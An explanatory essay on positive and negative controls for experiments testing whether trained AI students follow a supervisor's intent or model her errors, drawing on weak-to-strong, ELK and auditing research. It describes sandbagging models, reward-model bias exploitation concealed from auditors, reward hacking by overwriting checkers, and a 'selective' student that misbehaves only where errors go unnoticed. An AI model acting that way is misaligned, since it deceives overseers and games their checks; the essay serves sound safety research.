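# Positive controls for experiments on whether AI models follow intent or model their supervisor

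## What an intent experiment tests and what a control adds

When people train an AI model on a supervisor's answers, some of those answers may be wrong. A model more capable than its supervisor can learn to do the task the supervisor had in mind, or it can learn to predict what the supervisor would say, mistakes included. An intent experiment tests which of these a given training method produces. A positive control is a model that researchers deliberately build to predict its supervisor. They put it through the same test as the model under study to see whether the test detects this behavior.

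Suppose the instruction is "say whether this sum is correct", and the weak supervisor (the person or model that labels the training data) is a person who checks small sums without error. When she adds four-digit numbers, she always makes the leading digit one too high, so she accepts a result only if it contains that mistake. This error rule comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023), which describes language models finetuned (trained further) to judge sums this way whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The student, the more capable model that learns from the supervisor's labels, can add four-digit numbers correctly.

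| Item | Supervisor's label, and the answer of a student that models her | Intended answer, and the answer of a student that follows her intent |
|---|---|---|
| 14 + 23 = 37 | True | True |
| 14 + 23 = 47 | False | False |
| 4,812 + 3,759 = 8,571 | False | True |
| 4,812 + 3,759 = 9,571 | True | False |
| 4,812 + 3,759 = 8,471 | False | False |

The supervisor-modelling student and the intent-following student give the same answer wherever the supervisor is right. They give different answers only in the third and fourth rows. These are divergence items, on which the supervisor's answer differs from the intended answer. The last row shows that a hard item need not be a divergence item. The supervisor rejects 8,471 for a bad reason, but she is right to reject it. Both students would get full marks on a test made up entirely of such items, so the experimenters could not tell them apart.

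### The human simulator and the direct translator

The distinction between the two students goes back to a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions, and a search picks actions whose forecast video looks good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, even though nobody watching the video would notice it.

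The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to label with confidence. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that two different reporters would do well in this training. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's conclusions into human terms, and so answers with what a person *should* believe. The "human simulator" predicts what a person *would* believe after seeing the same video and actions. Both give the same answers on simple cases, but when a tampered camera shows a diamond that is no longer there, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is still in place.

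Training gives no reason to expect the first reporter over the second. If the labels contain no mistakes, both have the same loss (the error score that training drives down), and the outcome depends on which solution training reaches. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and gets the lower loss. In the sums example, both solutions have the same loss for a student that sees labels only for small sums. Once the training data also includes the supervisor's labels for large sums, predicting her labels gives the lower loss, and a student that follows her intent does so against the training signal.

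Better labels would expose some reporters that simulate an onlooker, but not all of them. Christiano and colleagues considered having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the outcome herself, since she knows what she did. A reporter that simulates an ordinary onlooker would then make errors in training. A reporter that simulates an onlooker who checks for every trick a human could devise would not make those errors, but it would still miss a trick that depends on physics no human understands. Intent experiments have the same problem, because divergence items written around one supervisor's known mistakes will not expose a student that models a more careful supervisor.

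### Weak-to-strong training and the performance gap recovered

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) turned the problem into an experiment that anyone with a small and a large model can run. The small model stands in for the fallible human. The experiment has three steps for each task.

1. They finetune the small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor. They then let it label a fresh set of examples, and some of these labels are wrong.
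2. They finetune a large model on the weak supervisor's labels. This is the student.
3. They finetune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task when nothing misleads it.

They score all three models against the correct answers and calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

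A student no better than its supervisor has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the PGR is 0.5. OpenAI's announcement of this work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), says the critical question is whether the strong model will generalize according to the supervisor's "underlying intent". Burns and colleagues name the human simulator as the failure they have in mind.

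The ratio is less informative than it looks, partly because it becomes erratic when the floor and ceiling are close together. Mallen and colleagues used a similar ratio to score probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On a dataset about capital cities, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, and one probe had a PGR of −8.43.

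A more serious problem for an intent experiment is that the PGR does not show which items the student got right. Suppose the test has 100 true-or-false items and the supervisor is wrong on 40 of them. One student gets all 60 of the others right and 10 of the 40. A second student gets 48 of the 60 right and 22 of the 40. Both score 70% and so have the same PGR, but the first repeats 30 of the supervisor's errors and the second repeats 18. Burns and colleagues therefore also measured agreement, the share of test items on which student and supervisor give the same answer, and looked separately at the items where the supervisor was wrong. In this example, agreement would be 90% for the first student and 66% for the second.

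Only systematic errors, the kind a student could learn to predict, create divergence items. If a supervisor slips at random on one hard sum in five, her most likely label for any sum is still the correct one. A student that only predicts her most likely label will therefore answer every sum correctly and have a very high PGR, even though it is modelling the supervisor. Largely for this reason, Mallen and colleagues built their wrong labels from plausible mistakes rather than random noise.

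Burns and colleagues also acknowledge that imitation may have been unusually easy to avoid in their set-up, which may inflate their results. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from so much human text, but the large models in these experiments had no comparable practice at predicting small models. So when a student departs from its supervisor's errors, there are at least two explanations. The training may favour intent, or the student may never have been able to imitate. The three steps include no large model already known to imitate its supervisor, so they don't directly show what such a student would have scored.

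### Positive and negative controls

Laboratories routinely use controls to resolve this sort of ambiguity. A PCR test for a virus copies a chosen stretch of genetic material and fluoresces as the copies accumulate. If a patient's sample stays dark, it may contain no virus, or the reagents may have failed. So the technician also runs a positive control, a sample known to contain the target sequence, which must light up. The technician runs a negative control too, usually water, which must stay dark.

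In February 2020, water controls revealed a fault in the first COVID-19 test kits from the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC began shipping the kits on the 5th, and within days several laboratories reported a signal from reactions that contained no viral material. Lee, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus...*, later reran a kit from that lot. For N3, one of the three viral targets, 97% of the water samples gave a false signal, compared with 0.5–2% when the reagents came from the CDC's earlier validation work or from a commercial vendor. Because of a design flaw, two components of the N3 reagents could bind to each other and produce fluorescence with no virus present. The CDC eventually dropped N3 from the test.

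A positive control could not have revealed this fault, because a test that gives a signal for water will also give one for virus. *Nucleic Acid and Immunological Diagnostics for SARS-CoV-2* therefore advises laboratories to suspect the entire set of results if the negative control gives any signal.

### Assay sensitivity

A positive control checks for what drug regulators call assay sensitivity. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of the international guideline ICH E10, defines this as a trial's "ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment". If a new drug does no better than placebo, either the drug does not work or the trial could not have shown that it did. The second is common, and the guideline lists depression, anxiety, angina and seasonal allergies among the conditions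 for which drugs that doctors consider effective regularly fail to beat placebo in well-run trials.

The guideline's remedy is a trial with three arms: the new drug, a placebo and an older drug with a proven effect. If the older drug beats the placebo and the new one does not, the failure is due to the new drug and not the trial. If neither beats the placebo, the trial provides no evidence about the new drug.

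An intent experiment resembles a drug safety trial more than a trial of whether a drug works, because the welcome result is an absence, in this case of students that model their supervisors. Under the guideline, researchers who want to show that a drug does *not* cause some adverse effect should ordinarily include another treatment that does cause it, since otherwise they cannot know that they would have seen the effect. The guideline allows an exception where earlier trials of the same design have reliably detected such effects. An intent experiment would qualify only if earlier experiments of the same design had regularly detected students that were modelling their supervisors.

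Sloppy work tends to hide differences, so investigators who aim to show a difference have good reason to be careful. The guideline warns that this incentive is weaker when the aim is to show no difference, because many kinds of error then favour the result the investigators want. This is a real concern for intent experiments, where too few divergence items, or supervisor errors too irregular for any student to learn, will make a supervisor-modelling student look like an intent-following one.

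### Which student is which control

An intent experiment looks for supervisor-modelling, so the positive control is a student that researchers have built to model its supervisor. The negative control is a student built to follow the supervisor's intent. Both are reference students, meaning that the researchers fix their type before the test begins. "Positive" means that the effect is present, as in the virus test, so the label can feel backwards when the effect is a fault.

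Each control reveals a failure that the other misses. If a test contains hardly any divergence items and passes every student as intent-following, the negative control gives the correct result, and only the positive control shows that the test can't detect supervisor-modelling. If a test instead counts any wrong answer on a hard sum as a sign of supervisor-modelling, the positive control gives the correct result, but the test also flags an intent-following student that makes mistakes with large numbers, as the CDC's kit flagged water. A test's miss rate is the share of supervisor-modelling students it passes, and its false alarm rate is the share of intent-following students it flags.

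Weak-to-strong training already includes something close to the negative control, the ceiling model. This model learned from correct labels, so it should give the intended answer on divergence items. It is an imperfect substitute because it never had to follow anyone's intent despite wrong labels. Researchers still have to add the positive control.

A supervisor-modelling reference student is a model organism. The term comes from biology, and in this field it means a model that researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can study it. Researchers at Anthropic argued for such models in *Model organisms of misalignment*, an August 2023 post. One use they proposed was to test which techniques catch deception that investigators already know is there.

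In the discussion under the post, a commenter described an experiment similar to the one with the sums, in which researchers finetune GPT-4 on easy maths problems with perfect labels and then ask how likely it is to answer harder ones as a 7th grader would, mistakes included, rather than as well as it can. Another participant objected that training a model to misbehave is little evidence of what models are inclined to do on their own. The commenter replied that the amount of pressure needed to instil a behaviour is itself a measure of inclination. A positive control doesn't depend on who was right, because it is meant to show that a test would catch a supervisor-modelling student if training had produced one, not how often training does so.

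The control depends on the built student resembling the students that worry people. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, note that research with model organisms assumes they represent deployed models well enough for the findings to carry over. They argue that researchers too often check only whether the intended flaw is present. Narrow training can also damage a model's general abilities or leave obvious traces in its activations, and an investigator may then find the flaw through traces that a naturally trained model would not have.

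## Calculating whether a test can tell the two students apart

Researchers have to measure a test's miss rate by running the test on reference students and counting its mistakes, because they can't work it out from the test's design. They can then use the miss rate to calculate how likely it is that a passing student is modelling its supervisor.

### A blind test on students of known type

The measurement has four steps.

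1. One group of researchers builds several students of each type. It confirms, on items that the test will not use, that each student behaves as intended.
2. Someone outside the testing group replaces the students' names with codes and keeps the key.
3. The testing group writes down which items it will score and what score counts as a pass.
4. The testing group runs the test on every student and records the verdicts. Only then does it see the key and count the supervisor-modelling students that passed (misses) and the intent-following students that failed (false alarms).

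Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used most of this design to study sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. A red team trained five models, some of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team had to find the sandbaggers without knowing how any of the models had been trained. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model, so it could not win by accusing all of them or none. The red team could also give benign models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to expose methods that react to anything unusual. The equivalent of such a model in an intent experiment is an intent-following student that makes ordinary mistakes on hard items.

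Medical researchers have similar rules for measuring the accuracy of a diagnostic test. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, their reporting checklist, STARD, includes defining the cut-off for a positive result, saying whether the people reading the test were masked, and giving confidence intervals. *STARD 2015* also recommends registering a study before it starts, to prevent selective reporting.

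Fixing the pass mark beforehand matters most when there are few students. Suppose a test's scores are pure noise and researchers run it on three students of each type. One time in 20, all three intent-following students will by chance score higher than all three supervisor-modelling ones, so some pass mark will separate the two types perfectly. A researcher who tries 14 unrelated ways of scoring the answers has about an even chance of finding one that seems to work. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science done with generative AI, therefore recommends running controls through the whole analysis, including any step where researchers select among results.

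A miss only counts against the test if the student was actually modelling its supervisor. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) shows how often models can lack the behaviour they are supposed to have. The researchers screened 13 models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of models trained to have known hidden behaviours. Under criteria fixed in advance, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the confidence interval for its lead over an unmodified model had to exceed 20 percentage points. Only seven of the 13 qualified. Had the researchers kept the other six, they might have blamed their detection method for missing behaviours that the models barely showed.

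The distortion can be large. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a positive control for a test on small language models. Researchers remove a direction from the model's activations that should matter for predicting a particular concept, and the test should detect the removal. In one of four set-ups, the removal did not have its intended effect in 93% of cases, so the test's detection rate of only 7% there does not mean that it missed 93% of working controls. The study relied on the control only in the two set-ups where the removal almost always had its intended effect, and there the detection rates were 79% and 100%. Those two rates may overstate how well the test works, because the study used the same score to decide whether a control was valid and whether the test had detected it. Using separate items in step 1 helps to avoid this problem.

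### Which items to score

The numbers in this example are invented. A test has 1,000 true-or-false items, and the weak supervisor gets 800 of them right. The other 200 are divergence items. A supervisor-modelling student and an intent-following student each get 97% of the 800 right. On the divergence items, the supervisor-modelling student gets 5% right and the intent-following student gets 90%.

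A selective student is harder to catch. Suppose the supervisor could discover her mistake on 180 of the divergence items if she checked them, perhaps with a calculator, but has no way to check the remaining 20. The selective student models her on those 20 items and follows her intent everywhere else.

| Student | Right on the supervisor's 800 correct items | Right on all 200 divergence items | Right on the 20 uncheckable items | Overall accuracy | PGR |
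|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor-modelling | 776 | 10 | 1 | 78.6% | −0.09 |
| Intent-following | 776 | 180 | 18 | 95.6% | 1 |
| Selective | 776 | 163 | 1 | 93.9% | 0.89 |

The PGR column uses the intent-following student's accuracy as the ceiling. The supervisor-modelling student's PGR is (78.6 − 80) / (95.6 − 80), or about −0.09. It is negative because this student copies nearly all of the supervisor's errors and adds a few of its own.

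Overall accuracy separates the students in the top two rows, but it hardly separates the selective student from the intent-following one. They differ by 17 items in 1,000, and a researcher who saw only the PGR would report that training had recovered 89% of the gap. Scoring the divergence items as a group, as Burns and colleagues did with items the supervisor got wrong, helps a little. The selective student repeats 37 of the supervisor's errors, and the intent-following student repeats 20. The difference is obvious only on the 20 uncheckable items, where the selective student scores 1 and the intent-following student scores 18, so researchers have to score those items separately. People would also depend on the student most on these items, because nobody can correct it there.

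The 800 items that the supervisor gets right can't distinguish the students, just as the small sums couldn't. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe the same difficulty with models that learn to aim for whatever their grading process rewards. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves in general that if two models respond identically to everything in a test, no rule for interpreting the results can tell them apart better than chance.

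Researchers still have to choose a pass mark for the 20 uncheckable items. Suppose a student needs 10 right to pass, and each item is an independent trial. The chance of wrongly classifying a student is then below one in a million, both for a student that gets 5% of such items right and for one that gets 90% right.

But another student might model the supervisor on only four of the 20 items. It would get about 15 right and pass more than 99.9% of the time. Raising the pass mark to 16 would cut its chance of passing to about 25%, but about 4% of intent-following students would then fail. The miss rate therefore depends on the degree of supervisor-modelling, and researchers should calculate it for the weakest degree they would want to catch.

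*Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study outside AI safety on models of emotion in audio, reported no effect in an analysis of physiological measurements from individual people, although its positive controls had passed. A calculation then showed that, with 30 trials per person, the analysis could not have detected an effect of any plausible size. The study recommends publishing such a calculation next to the controls.

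### What a pass is worth

Suppose a student passes the test. The chance that it is modelling its supervisor depends on how likely this was before the test (the prior) and on how often each type of student passes. Bayes' rule combines them:

$$P(\text{modelling} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{q\,m}{q\,m + (1-q)(1-f)}$$

Here *q* is the prior, *m* is the miss rate and *f* is the false alarm rate, so 1 − *f* is the share of intent-following students that pass.

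Suppose there are 1,000 students, 500 that follow intent and 500 that model their supervisor, and 95% of the intent-following students, or 475, pass the test. If the miss rate is 5%, 25 supervisor-modelling students also pass, so 25 of the 500 students who pass, or 5%, are modelling their supervisor. If the miss rate is 60%, 300 supervisor-modelling students pass, out of 775 passes in total, so a pass only lowers the chance that a student is modelling its supervisor from 50% to 39%.

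The calculation can't be done without a measured miss rate. With the other numbers unchanged, the answer could be anything from 0%, if the test catches every supervisor-modelling student, to 51%, if it catches none. Someone could guess a miss rate of 50% and get 34%, but that figure would be based on the guess rather than on the test.

The prior matters as much as the miss rate. This table gives the chance that a student that passes is modelling its supervisor, again assuming that 95% of intent-following students pass.

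| Chance before the test | Miss rate 5% | Miss rate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 7% |
| 50% | 5% | 39% |
| 80% | 17% | 72% |

The blind test can't supply the prior, because the researchers decided how many students of each type to build. Medical researchers have the same problem when they recruit sick and healthy people separately. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016) point out in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* that this design gives a test's sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false alarm rate), but not directly the chance that a person with a given result is ill. For an intent experiment, the prior has to come from theory or from other evidence about what the training method tends to produce, and people may disagree widely about it.

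When the prior is low, even a poor test leaves a low figure, and most of the reassurance comes from the prior. A post from Redwood Research takes roughly this view of current models. It argues that AI companies' alignment assessments aren't yet critical, because models at the level of Anthropic's Mythos already seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Future models may be more misaligned and better at evading detection, and developers would then have to rely more on the assessments.

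False alarms have a smaller effect on how informative a pass is, but they can make a fail nearly uninformative. At even prior odds, with both error rates at 5%, a student that fails has a 95% chance of modelling its supervisor. If the false alarm rate is 50%, that chance drops to 66%.

Rates that high do occur. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a blind auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read a model's answers and either described its hidden quirk or concluded that it had none. When the answers came from an unmodified Llama model, the auditor correctly found no quirk in only 49% of attempts with one prompt and 53% with another. Many of its false alarms were vague, harmless-sounding goals that would fit almost any model. Asking a model directly can also mislead. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a standard Llama model answered 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden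 objectives and training and falsely confessed on four of them, so a test that fails a model for a single confession would have failed this one.

### How many reference students a test needs

Suppose a test catches all ten supervisor-modelling reference students. Its miss rate may still be well above zero. If the true rate were 26%, the test would catch each student with probability 0.74 and all ten with probability 0.74¹⁰, which is about 0.05. So at 95% confidence the researchers can rule out only miss rates above 26%. For *n* students, all of them caught, the bound is

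$$m_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Clinical researchers need the same calculation when a small trial produces no adverse events. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a simple expression that also works at other confidence levels. For samples larger than 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut, the rule of three, which puts the bound at about 3/*n*.

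The right-hand column of the next table shows how likely it could still be that a student that passes is modeling its supervisor, if the miss rate were as high as the bound allows. The calculation assumes even prior odds and that 95% of intent-following students pass.

| Supervisor-modelling students, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate | Chance of supervisor-modelling after a pass, at that bound |
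|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 40% |
| 10 | 26% | 21% |
| 20 | 14% | 13% |
| 30 | 10% | 9% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |

These figures assume no misses. One miss among ten students raises the bound from 26% to 39%, and with one miss, researchers need 93 students to lower the bound to 5%. The same formula applies to false alarms, so researchers who want to show that both error rates are below 5% need at least 59 students of each type.

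Published tests of this general kind are much smaller. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit procedure on models trained to sabotage the company openly. A human working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two benign models. These results are compatible with a miss rate of up to 63% and a false alarm rate of up to 78%. They are good evidence that the procedure *can* catch an overt saboteur, as the title claims, but weak evidence about how often it would. Taylor and colleagues likewise say that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates.

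Building 59 students is feasible, at least with small models. The main *AuditBench* collection has 56 models. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 and then used them to train 96 more.

### Why seeds of one recipe are not independent samples

The easiest way to get 59 students is to run one recipe (a training method and a dataset) 59 times, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the order of the training examples. But the formula assumes that each student is an independent draw from all the supervisor-modelling students the test might be used on, and reruns of one recipe are closer to copies. Supervisor-modelling might, for example, arise in two ways, equally often, with the test always catching one kind and never the other. If all 59 students came from a recipe that produces the kind it catches, the researchers would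 report a miss rate below 5% when the true rate is 50%.

Szablewski and colleagues compared the effect of the seed with that of the recipe. They used several training methods to give small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and matched the models so that those with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to find the quirks with tools that read a model's activations. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, while changing the method often made a large one. One tool identified the quirk 41% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's transcripts. However, they compared data orderings for only one quirk, false beliefs about baking cakes. The tools rarely found that quirk under any recipe, which left less room for the seed to change the detection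 rate.

Wang and colleagues found a related effect when they retrained 80 published model organisms by a different method while keeping each one's hidden rule. One interpretability tool became more successful, with the largest gains on the organisms whose general abilities had recovered most.

These results apply most directly to tests that read activations. An intent test that scores only answers must give the same result for two students that answer every item identically, however researchers trained them. But different training recipes may produce students that model the supervisor on different items, as the selective student does, so an answer-based test can detect one and miss another.

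Sheshadri and colleagues give some idea of how large the difference can be for an auditor that mostly questions its target. They trained models to show each of 14 hidden behaviours under several recipes, and an automated investigator made ten guesses at each behaviour. Averaged across its tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest recipe and 22.2% on the hardest. Researchers who had used only the easiest recipe would have estimated a miss rate of about 49%, compared with about 78% on the hardest. The investigator ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools, which makes the result for each model more precise but does not add models to the sample.

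A standard correction from survey sampling shows roughly how much repetition is worth. With *R* recipes and *k* seeds of each, the effective number of independent students is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Rk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between the test's verdicts on two students from the same recipe. For six recipes with ten seeds each and a correlation of 0.9, the 60 students count as about 6.6. If the test catches all of them, the bound on the miss rate is then about 37% instead of 5%. More seeds would barely lower it, but more recipes would.

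Even with a varied set of recipes, a test can seem more accurate than it is if every student models its supervisor whenever it can. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when patients and controls come from separate groups, the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the healthiest, which inflates both sensitivity and specificity. It cites a review of 184 studies in which such designs tended to overestimate a test's performance threefold. The remedy for an intent test is to include students that model their supervisor on only some of the divergence items, and to report the miss rate separately for each recipe and each degree of modelling.

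## Building and checking the two reference students

Supervisor-modelling students differ in how often they repeat the supervisor's errors and in what they have learned about her. One might only copy a verdict in its input, while another might predict her verdicts on questions she has never labelled.

### Four ways to model a supervisor

The table lists the students in order of how hard they should be to catch, easiest first. The supervisor is again the person who makes the leading digit one too high when she adds four-digit numbers.

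| Student | Training data | What it learns | Tests it could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a visible label | Sums with her verdict in the prompt, scored against that verdict | To repeat the verdict | Tests whose prompts leave out the verdict, if the student can still add |
| Follows an error rule | Her labels for small and large sums | To expect a leading digit that is one too high | Tests on kinds of item that the rule does not cover |
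| Predicts her verdict on new kinds of item | Her labels for some kinds of item, and information about how she judges others | To work out what she would say | Tests that cover only her known mistakes, if later training has corrected those |
| Models her only where errors would go unnoticed | Correct labels where she can check, her own labels where she can't | Where her mistakes survive | PGR, and any test made up of items she can check |

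The order assumes a test that scores answers. It is a prediction, which only a blind test on all four students could confirm.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a way to train both the copying student and a matching honest one. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train language models on maths and coding tasks. Some models had a loophole, such as a hint in the prompt that they could copy, and others learned the same tasks without it. A model counted as "hacking" once its reward overtook that of the model with no loophole. The researchers then removed the hint or replaced it with a wrong one, and a small Qwen model that had learned to copy hints failed in both cases. An intent test can expose such a student similarly, by changing the visible verdict and checking whether the student's answer changes to match.

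A test that isn't aimed at copying may not find it. Some models in *AuditBench* have a hidden tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues' automated investigator identified this behaviour in only 17 of 64 attempts when it held ordinary conversations with these models, and in 41 of 64 when it could also read the results of Petri, a tool that stages longer conversations with the model under study.

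A student that follows an error rule needs no cue from the supervisor in the prompt. Burns and colleagues made training data for such students by taking correct labels and reversing those of the longest or shortest examples until the labels were as inaccurate as a real weak model's. Students learned these rules much faster than they learned a weak model's own errors. The "Bob" models from the opening example also follow an error rule. These students learn a pattern in the items and need not learn anything about the person who made the mistakes. If the prompt mentioned that the supervisor had bought a calculator, a rule-following student would still expect the wrong leading digit, while a student that predicts her verdicts would stop expecting it.

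Ordinary weak-to-strong training is not a dependable way to build either reference student. Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although all were trained to match the supervisor's labels. When the size gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as the student fitted the supervisor's errors. Researchers could save copies of a student at several points in such a run to get different degrees of supervisor-modelling, but they would have to measure the degree in each copy.

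The selective student is the hardest to build as intended. Suppose the supervisor can check any sum that fits on her eight-digit calculator. If researchers give correct labels for those sums and her own labels for longer ones, the student may learn only that the error begins at nine digits, which is an error rule with a different starting point. Researchers could instead train the student to respond to the chance of being noticed by varying the supervisor's tools and stating them in the prompt. They could then test it with a tool not used in training. If the new tool is a twelve-digit calculator, the errors should begin at thirteen digits.

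*AuditBench* has no student exactly like this, but some of its models misbehave only under narrow conditions. One gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary conversation. Once it had a tool that made the model write the *user's* side of a conversation, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the imagined users kept claiming to work at Anthropic. The equivalent for a selective student would be a way to find out which items it treats as uncheckable.

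No answer-based test could catch a selective student that judged whether the experimenters, rather than the supervisor, could check an answer. The experimenters can score an item only if they know its correct answer, so this student would follow their intent on every item they scored.

### A student that learned its grader's biases

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest example of a verdict-predicting student. The student's supervisor is a reward model, which scores answers during training in place of a person. The researchers built the student in three stages.

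1. They trained a language model on synthetic documents that described 52 invented biases of reward models. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish.
2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases in its answers.
3. They trained it not to reveal what it was doing when people tried to make it confess.

The student also exploited the other five biases, which its training had never rewarded. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain this. The student had learned about those five from documents describing what reward models score highly, and it seems to have combined that knowledge with a general tendency to do what graders reward. A test covering only the 47 trained habits would have missed this generalization.

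If the documents about reward models also describe AI systems that exploit the biases, the student might copy those systems without modelling its grader. Documents can instil a behaviour with no further training. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which an AI system had shown some behaviour, and the models adopted the behaviour when prompted to act as that system. To rule out this explanation, anyone who repeats the recipe should compare the student with a copy that was trained on the documents but skipped the second stage. The more the second stage increases the student's use of the five untrained biases, the stronger the case that it is modelling its grader.

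The biases were also fictional, so the student modelled the grader described in its documents rather than a real reward model. The researchers wrote that description, so the student's type is easy to know, but nobody can score the student against a real supervisor's labels.

Four teams then audited the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three could inspect its weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. They used behavioural attacks, searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into interpretable features. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not discover the objective.

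The fourth team's position is closest to that of an intent test that scores answers, but its failure doesn't show that such tests can't catch a student like this. One failed attempt is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%, and three successes out of three are compatible with a rate as low as 37%. These are also success rates for teams examining the same model, so the audit doesn't give a miss rate across different students. It doesn't give a false alarm rate either, because there was no benign model that the teams could have wrongly accused.

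### A student that responds to a description of its grader

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) wanted to make models more reliable when training feedback is poor. Their method also produces something close to a verdict-predicting student. In one experiment, a model saw a one-digit addition, a user's proposed answer and a label giving its evaluator's suggestibility, *s*, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. The model had to say whether the answer was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point and accepting it earned *s* points, so the model scored higher by rejecting wrong answers when *s* was below 1 and accepting them when *s* was above 1.

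The researchers then described an evaluator with a suggestibility of zero, well outside the training range. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the labels and 47.6% for models trained with shuffled labels, which no longer matched the rewards. As the described evaluator became more permissive, the model accepted more wrong answers. The shuffled-label results show that the model had to learn how the labels related to its reward, and that adding text to the prompt was not enough to change its behaviour.

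This is still weaker evidence of a model of the grader than the five untrained biases. The new evaluators were on the same numerical scale as the old ones, and the best answers for them were the same as for any evaluator below 1. The model may have learned only that a low number means it should be strict. In a second experiment, which goes a little further, Harris and colleagues trained models on political writing under four editorial profiles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then asked for writing under an "unbiased" profile absent from training. The share of even-handed responses was 64.8%, compared with 49.8% for models trained without profiles. But the original model, which had never seen the slanted writing, reached 82%, so some of this ability may have survived from before the training.

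Models can also extend exploits to new kinds of item without any description of the grader. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a model that trained on number puzzles where it could cheat by overwriting the program that checked its work. On a different set of coding problems, it cheated 39.6% of the time by writing the expected outputs directly into its code, a trick it had not met in training, compared with 11.5% for the original model. This student is a less convincing candidate than the one with reward-model biases, because it may have learned to get past automatic checks by any available means without learning anything about what a supervisor would believe.

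### Building an intent-following student

The simplest intent-following student learns from correct labels for the kinds of item that the supervisor gets wrong. A computer can supply these labels for the sums. A large enough set of labels with unpredictable errors can also work.

Another way is to train the student on the majority verdict of several supervisors whose errors are independent. If each supervisor is wrong on 20% of items, a majority of three is wrong on about 10% and a majority of nine on about 2%.

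Different mistakes don't guarantee different verdicts, though. Suppose one supervisor gets the leading digit wrong, a second forgets to carry and a third swaps the last two digits. They add 4,812 and 3,759 and get 9,571, 7,561 and 8,517. Their mistakes differ, but all three would reject the correct total, 8,571. A student trained on their majority verdict would learn to reject correct sums. So the researchers need supervisors who fail on *different items*, for instance one who struggles with sums, one with percentages and one with dates.

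*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) is a mathematical study of how to choose and weight several weak supervisors. A student filters out some of its supervisors' errors and learns others, so the weights that make the combined labels most accurate don't always produce the best student. A supervisor who seems worth including on accuracy alone may also be redundant. Researchers who use this method therefore have to check the student's answers, not just the labels.

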